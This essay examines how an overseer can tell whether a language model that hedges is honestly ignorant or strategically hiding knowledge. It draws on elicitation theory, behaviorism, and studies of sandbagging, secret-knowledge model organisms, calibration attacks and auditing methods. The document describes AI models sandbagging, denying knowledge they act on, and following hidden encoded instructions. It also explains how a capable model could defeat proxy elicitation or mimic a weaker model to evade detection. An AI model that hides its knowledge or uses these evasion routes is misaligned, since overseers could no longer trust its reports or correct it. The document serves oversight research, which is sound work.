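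Asking for a probability and rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this. A common method is the quadratic scoring rule, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the report and the truth. Someone who is neutral about risk and values money equally in every outcome does best by reporting their true belief. But Tsakas shows that the wife would do best to report 90% while believing 10%. By the same formula, the model above would report 60%.

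A preference about the truth causes distortion only when the truth changes how much the model values what it can win or lose by answering. If the model merely dislikes bypasses, so that their existence makes it worse off by a fixed amount whatever it says, its best choices don't change.

The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in letters to Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, who replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Some theorists have denied that it matters, because every combination of belief and value that fits someone's bets predicts their future bets equally well. Tsakas answers that people often want an expert's belief for a decision of their own, as when an investor consults a specialist in house prices. The company is in the investor's position, because it wants to know whether its password check is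 safe, not which bets the model will take.

### Asking about a proxy

As a remedy, Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the agent has no stake. In his example, the husband may join a drug trial in which a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. Once the wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took. The tester can therefore elicit how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Her belief about his recovery follows from the two answers.

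For the password program, the company could toss a coin after the model has read the code. On heads it runs an automatic repair tool, and it doesn't tell the model how the coin fell. The repair serves as what Tsakas calls a **proxy** if four conditions hold:

1. Given whether the program now contains a bypass, the model has no stake in whether the repair ran.
2. If the repair did not run, the model's belief about the bypass is the same as before the company mentioned any repair.
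3. The model accepts that the repair had a 50% chance of running.
4. The model thinks that the repair affects the chance of a bypass.

Suppose the model thinks the tool removes two bypasses out of three. The company asks for the probability that the repair ran, first supposing that the program now contains a bypass and then supposing that it doesn't. The model replies 25% and 87.5%. Let x be its probability that the program now contains a bypass. Since the overall chance of a repair is 50%,

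0.25x + 0.875(1 − x) = 0.50,

which gives x = 0.60. The probability of a bypass and no repair is then 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Dividing by the 50% chance of no repair gives 0.90, the model's confidence that the original program contained a bypass. An honest model that was 60% confident, with the same opinion of the tool, would have answered 25% and 66.7%.

The method works because each question concerns only one state of the world. If there is a bypass, every point is worth w₁ to the model however the coin fell, so w₁ doesn't affect its best answer. Small errors in the model's answers also have little effect on the estimate. If the model had answered 85% instead of 87.5%, the estimate would have been 87.5% instead of 90%.

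Tsakas says that nobody can check the first three conditions from choices among bets, so the tester has to defend them by common sense. Condition 1 is the weak point here. A model that is hiding its confidence has a stake in what its answers reveal, and a capable one could do the algebra above and reply 66.7%. The method can therefore correct for motives that distort a model's bets, and it might catch a strategic model that can't infer the questions' purpose, but it fails against one that can, for the same reason the thresholds fail.

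Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution must draw on preferences that extend beyond choices. Tsakas uses only choices but has to add assumptions that no choice can test, so both approaches need something that choices can't provide.

### Dropping the assumption of rationality

Everything so far assumes that the model does what best serves its goals, given its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They consider machines that learn human values by watching people, who are often forgetful, biased or misinformed.

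"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it values, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, meaning the agent's behavior in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its mistakes, including false beliefs. The paper proves that any policy can be paired with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function.

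A model that always says "I cannot say" about security flaws might value concealment and plan well. It might instead value openness but plan so badly that it always chooses the worst action by its own values. Or it might produce the phrase out of habit, regardless of reward, which is more or less what trained-in hedging is.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra symbols, so "values concealment and plans well" and "values openness and plans perversely" are about equally simple. The habit explanation is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the policy. They conjecture that the explanation people would find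 reasonable is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. All of these results depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language.

Nobody would seriously propose the perverse planner for a real model, but the reason is a prior view of what agents are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions and point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree when they judge one another. It is unclear how well these assumptions apply to language models. Knowing how a model was trained may be a better starting point, because a training record can make the habit explanation likely or unlikely, which the hedge itself can't do.

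### What strong assumptions allow

At the other extreme, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume a lot about the agent and derive what a tester can infer from its behavior. Their agent has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. The agent is "grounded" in the setting where the tester has observed it, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there match the real effects. It chooses what it expects to yield the most utility, and the tester can observe that utility.

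Even this is often not enough to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and the tester has complete data on how each works in ordinary patients. The company is considering using the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. One world model that fits the data perfectly implies that A would help 20% of these patients and B 80%. Another fits equally well but implies 80% for A and 40% for B. The tester can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict which treatment it would choose. The data show only that the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A lies between −40 and +80 percentage points.

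Behavior does narrow the range here, since without any data it would run from −1 to +1. Bellot and colleagues also give conditions under which a tester can rule out a decision completely. But if the AI learns only that something about its surroundings has changed, not how, the range returns to the full −1 to +1 and the tester can't rule out any decision.

Their last assumption matters most for hedging. They consider an agent that has come to pursue its own goal, which is related to the utility the tester observes but differs from it. If every patient who is healthy by the tester's measure has at least a 90% chance of also being healthy by the AI's measure, the range widens to between −0.64 and +0.82. If the tester knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the tester can't infer anything about the AI's choices in new settings.

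A strategic hedger is a case of this kind, because the tester sees r and c but not h. The grounding assumption doesn't help with the password question either, because it ties the agent's beliefs to outcomes the tester can observe, and nobody at the company knows whether the bypass exists. So the results show that an agent's beliefs leave traces in its behavior when its aims are known, but the aims behind a suspicious hedge are in dispute.

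### Whether a motive can exist without ever showing

All these results depend on the assumption that the model has an actual belief and motive, even if no one can discover them. So does the third premise of the argument about identical policies, since it requires one model to hedge honestly and the other strategically. If the two models would give the same replies in every possible conversation, one can reasonably ask what it means to call one of them strategic.

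Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, describes and attacks **logical behaviorism**, the doctrine that all talk about mental events can be translated into talk about actual or potential behavior. Under this doctrine, calling a model strategic would only describe how it would act in various circumstances, for example that it would answer once hedging stopped benefiting it. Two models with the same policy would act the same way in every circumstance, so they could not differ in motive. Premise 3 would therefore be false of any pair that satisfied premise 2, and the test would have missed nothing.

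Few behaviorists have held that each state of mind has its own characteristic behavior. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, a defense of behaviorism, they have typically claimed only that being in one state of mind instead of another makes a discoverable difference to how someone is disposed to behave. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, and it still contradicts premise 3 if replies are the only behavior that counts.

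The payoff model suggests what is probably the best objection to behaviorism. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block credits Putnam and other critics with the point that a desire for a goal cannot be a disposition to do whatever leads to it, because the agent may not know what leads to it. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, makes the more general point that behaviorists struggle to analyze one mental property without appealing to others. In the payoff model, no pattern of hedging corresponds to h = 0.7 alone, because what a model with that payoff does also depends on p. A behaviorist can reply that behavior determines belief and motive jointly, to the extent that it determines them at all, and that there is no further fact of the matter. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to accept for a model that may or may not have worked out which line of the code contains the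 bypass.

The rival answer is that belief and motive are inner states that normally cause behavior but can exist without their usual effects. Putnam compares pain to a disease. When doctors discovered that a virus caused polio, they concluded that some patients who had every symptom but not the virus had never had polio. The word "polio" had always referred to whatever normally produces the symptoms. In the same way, he argues, pain is the normal cause of wincing and groaning, so it doesn't consist of them.

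Putnam then imagines a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain as others do but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. At most they mention it, in a pleasant voice. After millions of years, even their children are born with this self-control. Putnam finds it absurd to deny that they can feel pain. *brains and behavior* (2002), a short commentary on Putnam's paper, recounts a further version in which these people don't talk about pain either, and scientists eventually detect it by learning to decode a kind of wave from their brains.

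A strategic model whose policy matches an honest model's hides its knowledge as Putnam's super-spartans hide their pain. But the behaviorist can reasonably reply that super-spartans do differ from people without pain in discoverable ways. Putnam imagines converting one to ordinary habits, after which the man winces and reports that his earlier pains were no milder. Even in the extreme version, brain waves could reveal the pain. The story therefore shows that ordinary behavior can fail to reveal an inner state, but leaves open whether a state could exist that nothing would reveal.

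Putnam thinks the conversion supports his own side. If one convert proves that the whole community feels pain, he asks, would it have been wrong to say so if that man had never lived? A behaviorist can answer that the claim depends on how the others would behave if someone converted them, whether or not anyone does. For a language model, further training corresponds to conversion. On this broader view, a model that would state the location of the bypass after a little retraining already differs in its dispositions from one that would not, even if their present policies are identical. Both sides can then accept premise 3 and disagree only about whether the inner state explains the disposition or is just that disposition.

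Putnam's people have the inner state without the behavior. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues for the importance of inner processes using the reverse case, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length and answers each remark by looking up a reply its programmers chose in advance. The machine responds just as an intelligent person might, in actual and merely possible conversations, but nearly everyone agrees that it isn't intelligent. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. If he is right, two models with the same policy could easily differ in whether either of them is withholding anything. A lookup table that stores "I cannot say" beside every question about security isn't withholding anything, because it contains no other answer to those questions.

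One objection is that the machine only relays what its programmers decided to say, so the fault lies in the kind of talking it does, and we can't conclude anything from its inner workings. The more serious objection, at least for anyone interested in real systems, is that the machine would be too big to build. With only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word conversations, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Anything that fits in a computer would have to work out its replies instead of looking them up, and perhaps anything that does this well enough is intelligent.

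This objection is much weaker against hidden knowledge. It relies on intelligent conversation being so hard to produce that few mechanisms can do it, whereas hedging is easy. An ordinary model could answer "I cannot say" because of a short rule, a habit left by training, real ignorance or a careful plan. Block's claim that the same behavior can come from different processing is therefore more plausible for a hedge than for the conversations he had in mind.

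### Two tests of trained-in hedging

Trained-in hedging is a useful test of both answers. Suppose a model is 97% confident of the bypass but hedges out of trained-in caution. On the dispositional view, it counts as strategic if its hedging follows the payoffs. If the company convincingly promises never to restrict it for finding flaws, a model that hedged to avoid restriction has a reason to answer, whereas one that hedged from habit should continue. This difference can show up in ordinary conversation. But a strategic model that distrusts the promise will also keep hedging. If it does so in every conversation, only a disposition in the broader sense, such as its response to retraining, could distinguish it from the habitual hedger, and retraining might well affect both in the same way.

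The view based on inner states instead defines a strategist as a model with one internal state that represents the answer and another that represents the advantage of withholding it and helps cause the hedge. A model with trained-in hedging has only the first state. But "represents the advantage" is vague for a neural network. Training favored the hedge because it was advantageous, so in a sense the advantage did cause it, only earlier. Bellot and colleagues mention a bear that hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Similarly, a model with trained-in hedging hedges as if it wanted to avoid blame. Whether that makes it strategic depends on whether "as if" is enough or the model's workings must contain a plan. The question may have no definite answer for some models between the clear cases.

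The inner-state view works better for one variant. Suppose the training that rewarded caution also made the model lose its ability to find bypasses. Its replies might not change, but it would no longer be withholding anything, and its hedges would now be true.

### What the distinction is worth to an overseer

The company can leave much of this dispute unsettled, because it most needs to find out whether the model knows the answer. If the model is withholding the answer, the company can recover it, for instance by training the model to respond frankly, but this training won't supply an answer the model doesn't have.

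Suppose an attempt at recovery costs $20,000. It succeeds half the time if the model knows of a bypass and never if it doesn't, and learning about the bypass would save the company $1 million. If the company is 10% confident that the model knows, the attempt is worth 0.10 × 0.50 × $1 million = $50,000 on average, so the company should go ahead, as it should at any confidence above 4%. The calculation is the same whether the hedge is strategic or trained in, since the knowledge exists in both cases. It would also be the same for a company run by strict behaviorists, who could say they were paying to change what the model is disposed to say.

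Motive matters more for what the company should expect afterwards. A model that is cautious out of habit has no reason to resist losing the habit, but one that hedges because hedging benefits it may also hedge during the recovery attempt. The 50% success rate would then be too optimistic, and a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the model had nothing to tell.

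## Behavior that honest ignorance could not produce

Some behavioral test can expose a strategic model unless an honest model could have the same policy. Many strategic models will have policies that no honest model could have, because a model that lacks an answer can't make its replies depend on that answer. If a model claims to have no information about the answer but its replies depend on it, the claim is false. Replies that don't depend on the answer don't confirm the claim, since a model that has the information could also reply that way.

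The company in the password example could apply this by making questions whose answers it knows. It takes 100 other programs, tosses a coin for each and plants a bypass whenever the coin lands heads. It then asks the model whether each program contains a bypass and insists on a yes or a no, even if the model is only guessing. Let a be the share of answers that the model gets right. If it does equally well on both kinds of program, each reply carries

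I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about the truth, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question. For a model that is right 90% of the time, I is 0.53. It is also 0.53 for a model that is right only 10% of the time, because the company could reverse every reply and be right 90% of the time. I is 0 only when the model is right exactly half the time.

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that the replies can't carry more information about the truth than the model has, though they can carry less. A result of 0.53 bits therefore means the model has at least that much information, while a result of 0 is compatible with any amount.

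A **signature** is a pattern of behavior that is improbable under every policy in the honest set. Identifying one requires more than ruling out ignorance, because an honest model can also be misinformed or know more than it realizes. Each pattern below has a possible innocent explanation, and its value as evidence depends on how well the tester can rule that explanation out.

### Scoring below chance

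A model that guesses on 100 two-option questions gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that it gets 35 or fewer right is the sum of C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ for k from 0 to 35, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 100. This comes to about 0.2%, so a score of 35 is strong evidence against guessing. A score of 50 shows nothing, because an informed model can get it too. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers, deliberately gets a fraction w of those wrong and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

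s(1 − w) + (1 − s)/2 = ½ + s(½ − w),

which is below one half only if the model spoils more than half of what it knows. A model that knows 80 answers would have to get 55 of them wrong to end up with 35.

Clinicians developed this kind of test to detect feigned impairments. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Someone who couldn't compare the coins would have chosen correctly about half the time, and would have had only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong ten times in a row.

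In another case, a patient had to remember a five-digit number and then pick it out from a pair of numbers. He did this 24 times at each of three delays (5, 10 and 15 seconds). A five-year-old did better than chance at all three. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15, apparently because he thought a longer delay should make the task harder.

Bigler (2014), in *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, calls a score below chance the only statistical proof of intent. He is much more cautious about scores that are above chance but below a test's pass mark. In some studies, 20% or more of brain-injured patients may score in this range. One of his examples is a man with severe frontal lobe injuries who scored 78% on a test with a pass mark of 85%. He was in a lawsuit, which gave him a reason to do badly,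 but his injury had also left him apathetic. A language model that does worse than expected but better than chance poses the same problem, since it may be withholding answers or may be weaker than the tester thought.

The test also misses many people who are feigning. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test detects 40% to 60% of them and correctly clears about 95% of genuine performers. Close to half of those who feign try to mix right and wrong answers to keep their score near chance. Orthey and colleagues looked for traces of this in 73 people pretending to be red-green color-blind. People who try to act randomly tend to switch between two options too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 trials, the number of switches distinguished one group of pretenders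 from simulated guessers with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

For a second group, the team made the colors fainter on some trials. Counting switches no longer worked reliably, but 28% of the pretenders let the faintness influence which answers they got wrong, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. This idea is useful for testing models because it relies on the pretender misunderstanding what real ignorance looks like, but a capable model may understand it better than these volunteers did.

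A low score is informative only if the test has enough questions. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, warn against treating 1 divided by the number of options as a fixed chance score, because guessers' scores vary around it. On 20 questions with ten options each, a guesser gets 2 right on average but none right 12% of the time, so even a score of zero is weak evidence. A guesser's probability of scoring zero falls below 5% at 29 ten-option questions, or at 5 two-option questions.

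In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical test on three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Cacioli used 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics, all with ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. Each model answered every question under four conditions, for a total of 24,000 trials. In the first condition, the model was asked to answer normally. In the second, it was told to underperform deliberately. In the third, it was given one of three strategies, each for about a third of the questions, which were to imitate a struggling student, contradict the consensus or pick the option least likely to be correct. In the fourth, it was only warned that the stakes were high.

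Before collecting any data, Cacioli decided to pursue the method further only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10% when he told the models to underperform. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. But two of the models could score far below chance. When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen got 2.4% right in economics and Phi got 3.0%.

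Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same answers as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, but largely by choosing options in the middle of the list. It picked E 32% of the time and F 26%. On physics questions where the right answer was E, Llama's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

The "least likely" results also show how little a model has to know to score below chance. Qwen got 34% of the physics questions right when it was trying and 3% when it looked for the worst option. To score 3%, it only had to recognize that the right answer wasn't the worst of ten, which is much easier than finding the right answer. A below-chance score on such a test rules out complete ignorance, but a model that knows so little could still say "I'm not sure" in good faith. With two options, the two tasks are equally hard, because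 rejecting one answer means choosing the other.

Cacioli proposes looking for a shift in answer positions instead. Llama's shift would have been obvious even to a tester without the correct answers. The tester does need a record of how the model answers when it is trying, since honest models can favor certain positions too. Phi picked J, the last option, 19% of the time under the ordinary instructions. Cacioli kept the options in a fixed order, so he can't fully separate a preference for position E from a preference for the options that appeared there. Shuffling the options would solve this. Any rule based on position alone would then get 10% right on average, so a model scoring well below that would have to be using the content of the options.

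His results are weak evidence about capable models with their own reasons to underperform, because he tested small models from 2024 whose only reason was an instruction. A more capable model might choose its errors based on content, in which case the clinical test would apply directly.

The main innocent explanation for a below-chance score is a false belief. If a model learned from an outdated manual that a certain encryption function is safe, its answers about that function will all be wrong but honest. However, it would normally give those answers confidently. The score is therefore more suspicious if the model claims to be guessing, and if its errors span topics that share no misconception.

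### Being right more often than the stated confidence allows

High accuracy can also show that a model is less ignorant than its hedging suggests. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, states 50% confidence each time and gets 90 right. If its real chance of being right were 50% on each question, the probability of getting at least 90 right would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The same test works when the stated confidence varies. If the model states confidences p₁, …, pₙ on n independent questions, the number of right answers should be close to the sum of the pᵢ, with a variance equal to the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With 60 answers at 50% and 40 at 70%, the model should get about 58 right, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Getting 75 right would be 3.5 standard deviations above that, which would happen by luck about twice in 10,000 tests if the stated confidences were accurate.

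*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle against a dishonest institution. Its example is a bank whose model approves or rejects loan applications but abstains when its confidence is too low. The bank could secretly lower the model's confidence for applicants it doesn't want, sending them into a slow review instead of openly rejecting them.

To show that this is feasible, Rabanser and colleagues built an attack called Mirage. It trains the model further so that, for the targeted group, its probabilities are nearly even but still favor the correct answer. With C possible answers, the correct one should get a probability of

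ε + (1 − ε)/C,

and every other answer (1 − ε)/C. In their loan experiment there are two outcomes and ε is 0.20, so the target is 60% against 40%. The group consisted of applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model predicted repayment correctly for 93.6% of this group before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing.

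The defense compares confidence with accuracy. The auditor runs the model on a reference set with known outcomes and sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = the sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For example, if a tenth of all predictions have a stated confidence of 50% and are right 90% of the time, they contribute 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the total.

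Mirage raised this error by a factor of roughly two to three in all five datasets. In the loan data, it rose from 0.009 to 0.029. The gap within the single bin that the attack aimed at was larger, at 0.11 for loans and 0.58 for an image dataset where the attack targeted willow trees. The loan gap is perhaps surprisingly small for a group that is 94% predictable and has a target confidence of 60%. Presumably the bin also contained applicants about whom the model was truly unsure, which diluted the effect.

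A bank could try to cheat by reporting confidences that its real model never produced. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the bank prove it did the calculation correctly without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant for the small loan model, but 333 seconds per image for a larger model that estimates age from faces.

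The test has two limits. The reference set has to include the targeted group, and detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed members of that group from the set. They also treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, because models can be badly calibrated without anyone intending it. Unintended miscalibration is a serious concern for language models, since even GPT-5's hedges changed their meaning between datasets in Liu and Cohan's tests. A model whose training rewarded modesty may well be right 75% of the time when it states 50% confidence.

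The attack is detectable because the bank wants to keep the model's predictions accurate. A model that only feigns ignorance doesn't need accurate answers. If it states 50% confidence and picks its answers at random, it will be right about half the time and pass the calibration test. The test therefore forces a strategic model to give up accuracy, but can't force the model to reveal its knowledge.

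### Accuracy that changes with the setting

Some models may withhold answers only when they think someone is testing them. A tester can look for this by asking each question twice, once worded like an exam and once like a casual message. Only questions with different results in the two versions provide evidence about the effect of the wording. Suppose there are 30 of these, and the model gets 24 right only in the casual version and 6 right only in the exam version. If the wording made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 24 or more favoring the casual version would be about 0.07%.

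In January 2026, a researcher tested models on 200 questions about hazardous biology, each worded both formally and casually, with loose spelling and punctuation in the casual version. A system prompt told three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer wrongly if a question looked like part of a laboratory's evaluation and correctly if it looked like a real user's. All three did at least 50% worse on the formal versions. Without that system prompt, accuracy was nearly the same for both wordings, so the formal wording alone does not explain the gap.

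This was an easy case, because the system prompt described almost exactly the difference that the test measures. The researcher could also remove the prompt to see how an honest model would behave. A company can't do this with a model that has its own reason to withhold, so it would have to estimate from other models how much difference an honest model would show. Even honest models may be more cautious with formal questions about dangerous subjects, because their training encouraged it. The test also can't catch a model that hedges in casual conversation too.

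Comparing accuracy requires known answers, which a detector that works from the text alone would not need. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that convert each reply into a list of numbers and classify it as honest or deceptive. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the texts came from a mix of models, but 2% when they all came from one model. They had learned to recognize which model wrote a text, and could do this equally well when both models were honest. The same confusion could mislead a tester who compares a model with a reference model.

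Lin and colleagues found a similar flaw in monitoring, where one model rates how suspicious another's replies are. The ratings largely reflected whether answers were wrong, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. An overseer who relied on them would tend to accuse an honest model when it didn't know the answer.

The researchers' own alternative, cross-context consistency, caught 67% of sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases. If a company is 10% confident that a model is strategic before the test, a flag would raise that to about 60%, and a pass would lower it to about 4%. These rates come from particular kinds of sandbagging, though, and other kinds may be easier or harder to catch.

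*Same Question, Different Lies*, by the same team, explains the method more fully. The team asks a model the same question in several wordings and measures how much the replies differ, without using the correct answers. They assume that a model that lacks an ability is confused in the same way each time, while a model that pretends has to decide each time how to appear weak, and those decisions may not match. They compare this to an employee who does poor work on purpose and doesn't always hold back in the same places.

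The premise is plausible, but instability has another common cause. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested 16 models on six benchmarks and found that stable answers tend to be correct. Its rationale is that a well-supported answer should survive changes of context, which would make unstable replies a sign of honest ignorance. The two results don't contradict each other, because one concerns models that are trying to answer and the other compares real with feigned weakness. But an overseer who doesn't know whether a model is trying could easily interpret unstable replies either way. A model that replies "I cannot say" to every wording is stable under both methods, whatever it knows.

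Detectors also perform worse on kinds of deception that are new to them. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic described training open models to recognize their own lies. Their score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but was about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) finds that developers can make a model underperform with no visible sign in its answers or its chain of thought.

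### Using knowledge while denying it

A model may also act on information it says it doesn't have. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The team had chosen each secret, so they could check whether an auditor's guess was right.

In the "User Gender" setting, researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model, on answers to 500 personal questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle. All the answers suited a user of one gender, say a woman, but none stated the gender. Further examples taught the model to deny knowing it. The model then gave advice suited to a woman, but when someone asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information.

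The "Taboo" models, also based on Gemma, gave hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never said it. In the "Secret Side Constraint" setting, a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B, received an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard code that makes text look like random letters and digits. The hidden instruction might be to reply in Polish or to use exactly three sentences. The model followed the instruction but refused to reveal it.

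Cywiński and colleagues confirmed that the models used their secrets. The gender model, for instance, answered two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The original model scored about the same as chance, and the trained one about the same as a model given the gender openly.

Such behavior is stronger evidence against a model's denial when the secret varies. A model that picked at random between answers suited to a man and answers suited to a woman would pick the woman's 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. But a model that assumes every user is a woman would also do this, and could truthfully say that it doesn't know the user's gender. A default like this can't explain how a model responds to the encoded instructions, because they change from one prompt to the next and its behavior changes with them. Testers should therefore vary the secret wherever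 possible and check whether the replies change with it.

Cywiński and colleagues also tested how easily an auditor could extract the secrets. A smaller language model acted as the auditor, with one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. Direct questions usually got a refusal, which contained no clues. The most effective method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to let the model write the *user's* next message, since its training in secrecy applied mainly to its own replies.

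| Setting | What the model hides | Success after direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| User Gender | The gender it assumes for the user | Over 90% when the auditor wrote the start of the reply or let the model write the user's message |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction that it follows | Over 90% with the same two methods |
| Taboo | A word that it gives hints about | Low with nearly all methods, but notably better when the auditor also asked for the word in another language |

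Methods that examined the models' internals also helped in the first two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues caution that the models learned their secrets in a single round of training and that a longer conversation might have revealed them anyway.

Writing the start of a reply looks like an intervention, but it leaves the model unchanged and only reveals an improbable part of its policy. The probability of a complete reply is

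π(opening and continuation | h) = π(opening | h) × π(continuation | h, opening).

If a model begins with "My secret is:" only once in ten million replies, a tester would need about ten million samples to see how such a reply continues. The tester can see this immediately by supplying the opening. But two models with identical policies would still continue in the same way, as long as both had some chance of producing that opening themselves.

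The company could write "The bypass is in the function" and have the model complete the sentence. An ignorant model would also name a function, so the answer alone proves nothing. But the company can then inspect that one function instead of 40,000 lines. If the program has several hundred functions and the bypass is in the one the model named, the model is unlikely to have just been lucky, though it might have had a useful hunch without a firm opinion.

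### Other patterns and the price of avoiding them

A tester can detect three other patterns without knowing the correct answers. In the first, a model's hedging may vary with its incentives in a way that a single level of confidence can't explain. The earlier calculation with different stakes was meant to detect this. The test is most useful if the tester changes only what the model gains by hedging and keeps the penalty for an error the same.

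A model may say it has no idea yet make the same guess every time. If it were picking at random from 40 functions, it would almost never name the same one in ten separate conversations. But an honest model might do so if one function has a suspicious name. The tester can check for this by renaming and reordering the functions between conversations. If the guesses still follow the same piece of code, the model is responding to something in the code itself.

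The last pattern is a failure to respond to decisive evidence. Suppose the company shows the model a log entry that is 99 times as likely to appear if the program has a bypass as if it doesn't. A model that honestly put the chance of a bypass at 50% should raise it to 99%. If it still replies "I cannot say", its hedge doesn't reflect its confidence. This doesn't show that it knew the answer beforehand, because a model that learned to hedge in training might give the same reply even if it had no idea.

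| Pattern | What honest ignorance predicts | Innocent explanation | Correct answers needed? | What a strategist must give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring below chance | A score near chance when the tester shuffles the options | False beliefs or misleading questions | Yes | Avoiding every answer it knows; on two-option questions it must get about half of them right |
| Being right more often than stated | Accuracy close to the stated confidence | Poor calibration, or training that rewarded modesty | Yes | The accuracy of the answers it hedges on |
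| Accuracy that changes with the setting | Similar accuracy in tests and casual use | One wording is harder or prompts more caution | Yes for accuracy, no for comparing replies | Showing its skill in any setting that a tester might imitate |
| Using knowledge while denying it | No benefit from the hidden fact in related tasks | A default assumption, or information it can use but not report | Usually, to recognize the benefit | Any use of the knowledge where a tester might see it |
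| Hedging that varies with incentives | Changes that one level of confidence can explain | Misunderstood stakes, or caution that high stakes trigger | No | The gain from hedging only when it pays |
| Repeated guesses that agree | Guesses spread over the plausible options | A shared default, such as a suspicious name | No | Its best guess, which it must replace with varied ones |
| Failure to respond to decisive evidence | A clear move toward the answer that the evidence supports | Misread evidence, or trained-in hedging | No, but the tester must know what the evidence implies | The hedge itself, once the evidence is in |

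## Hedging strategies that match honest ignorance

A strategic model can avoid all of these patterns if it gives up enough. It leaves no signature if some knowledge state would make an honest model behave in the same way. In symbols, let πₖ be the policy of an honest model with knowledge state k. A strategic policy σ leaves no signature if there is a k for which

σ(y | h) = πₖ(y | h)

for every reply y and every conversation h that a test can reach.

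The same knowledge state k has to account for every conversation, which is harder than explaining one hedge at a time. Suppose a model says in one conversation that it can't read the programming language of the login routine, but in another it makes the same routine run faster without breaking it. Each response is consistent with some k, but no single k accounts for both.

The criterion doesn't limit how odd the matching knowledge state k can be. An honest model could conceivably understand every kind of security flaw except those in login routines, though nobody would expect it to. So it matters how ordinary k is, as well as whether such a state exists.

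### Behaving like a weaker model

A model that always acts like a less capable one meets the criterion by definition. The knowledge state that its behavior matches is ordinary, since real models exist at every level of ability.

To pass as a weaker model, a strong model has to match the weaker model's accuracy at each level of difficulty as well as its average score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. A strong model gets 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right, while a typical weaker model gets 85% and 30%, for an average of 57.5%. If the strong model replaced a random 30% of its right answers with wrong ones, it would have about the same average, but it would get 66.5% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones right. A tester who scored the two groups separately would see that difficulty affected this model's accuracy much less than that of ordinary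 weak models.

If a model imitates honest ignorance closely, the tester can have grounds for suspicion only from outside the transcripts, such as the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. This evidence is fairly weak, because ordinary training problems can leave a large model less capable than its size suggests.

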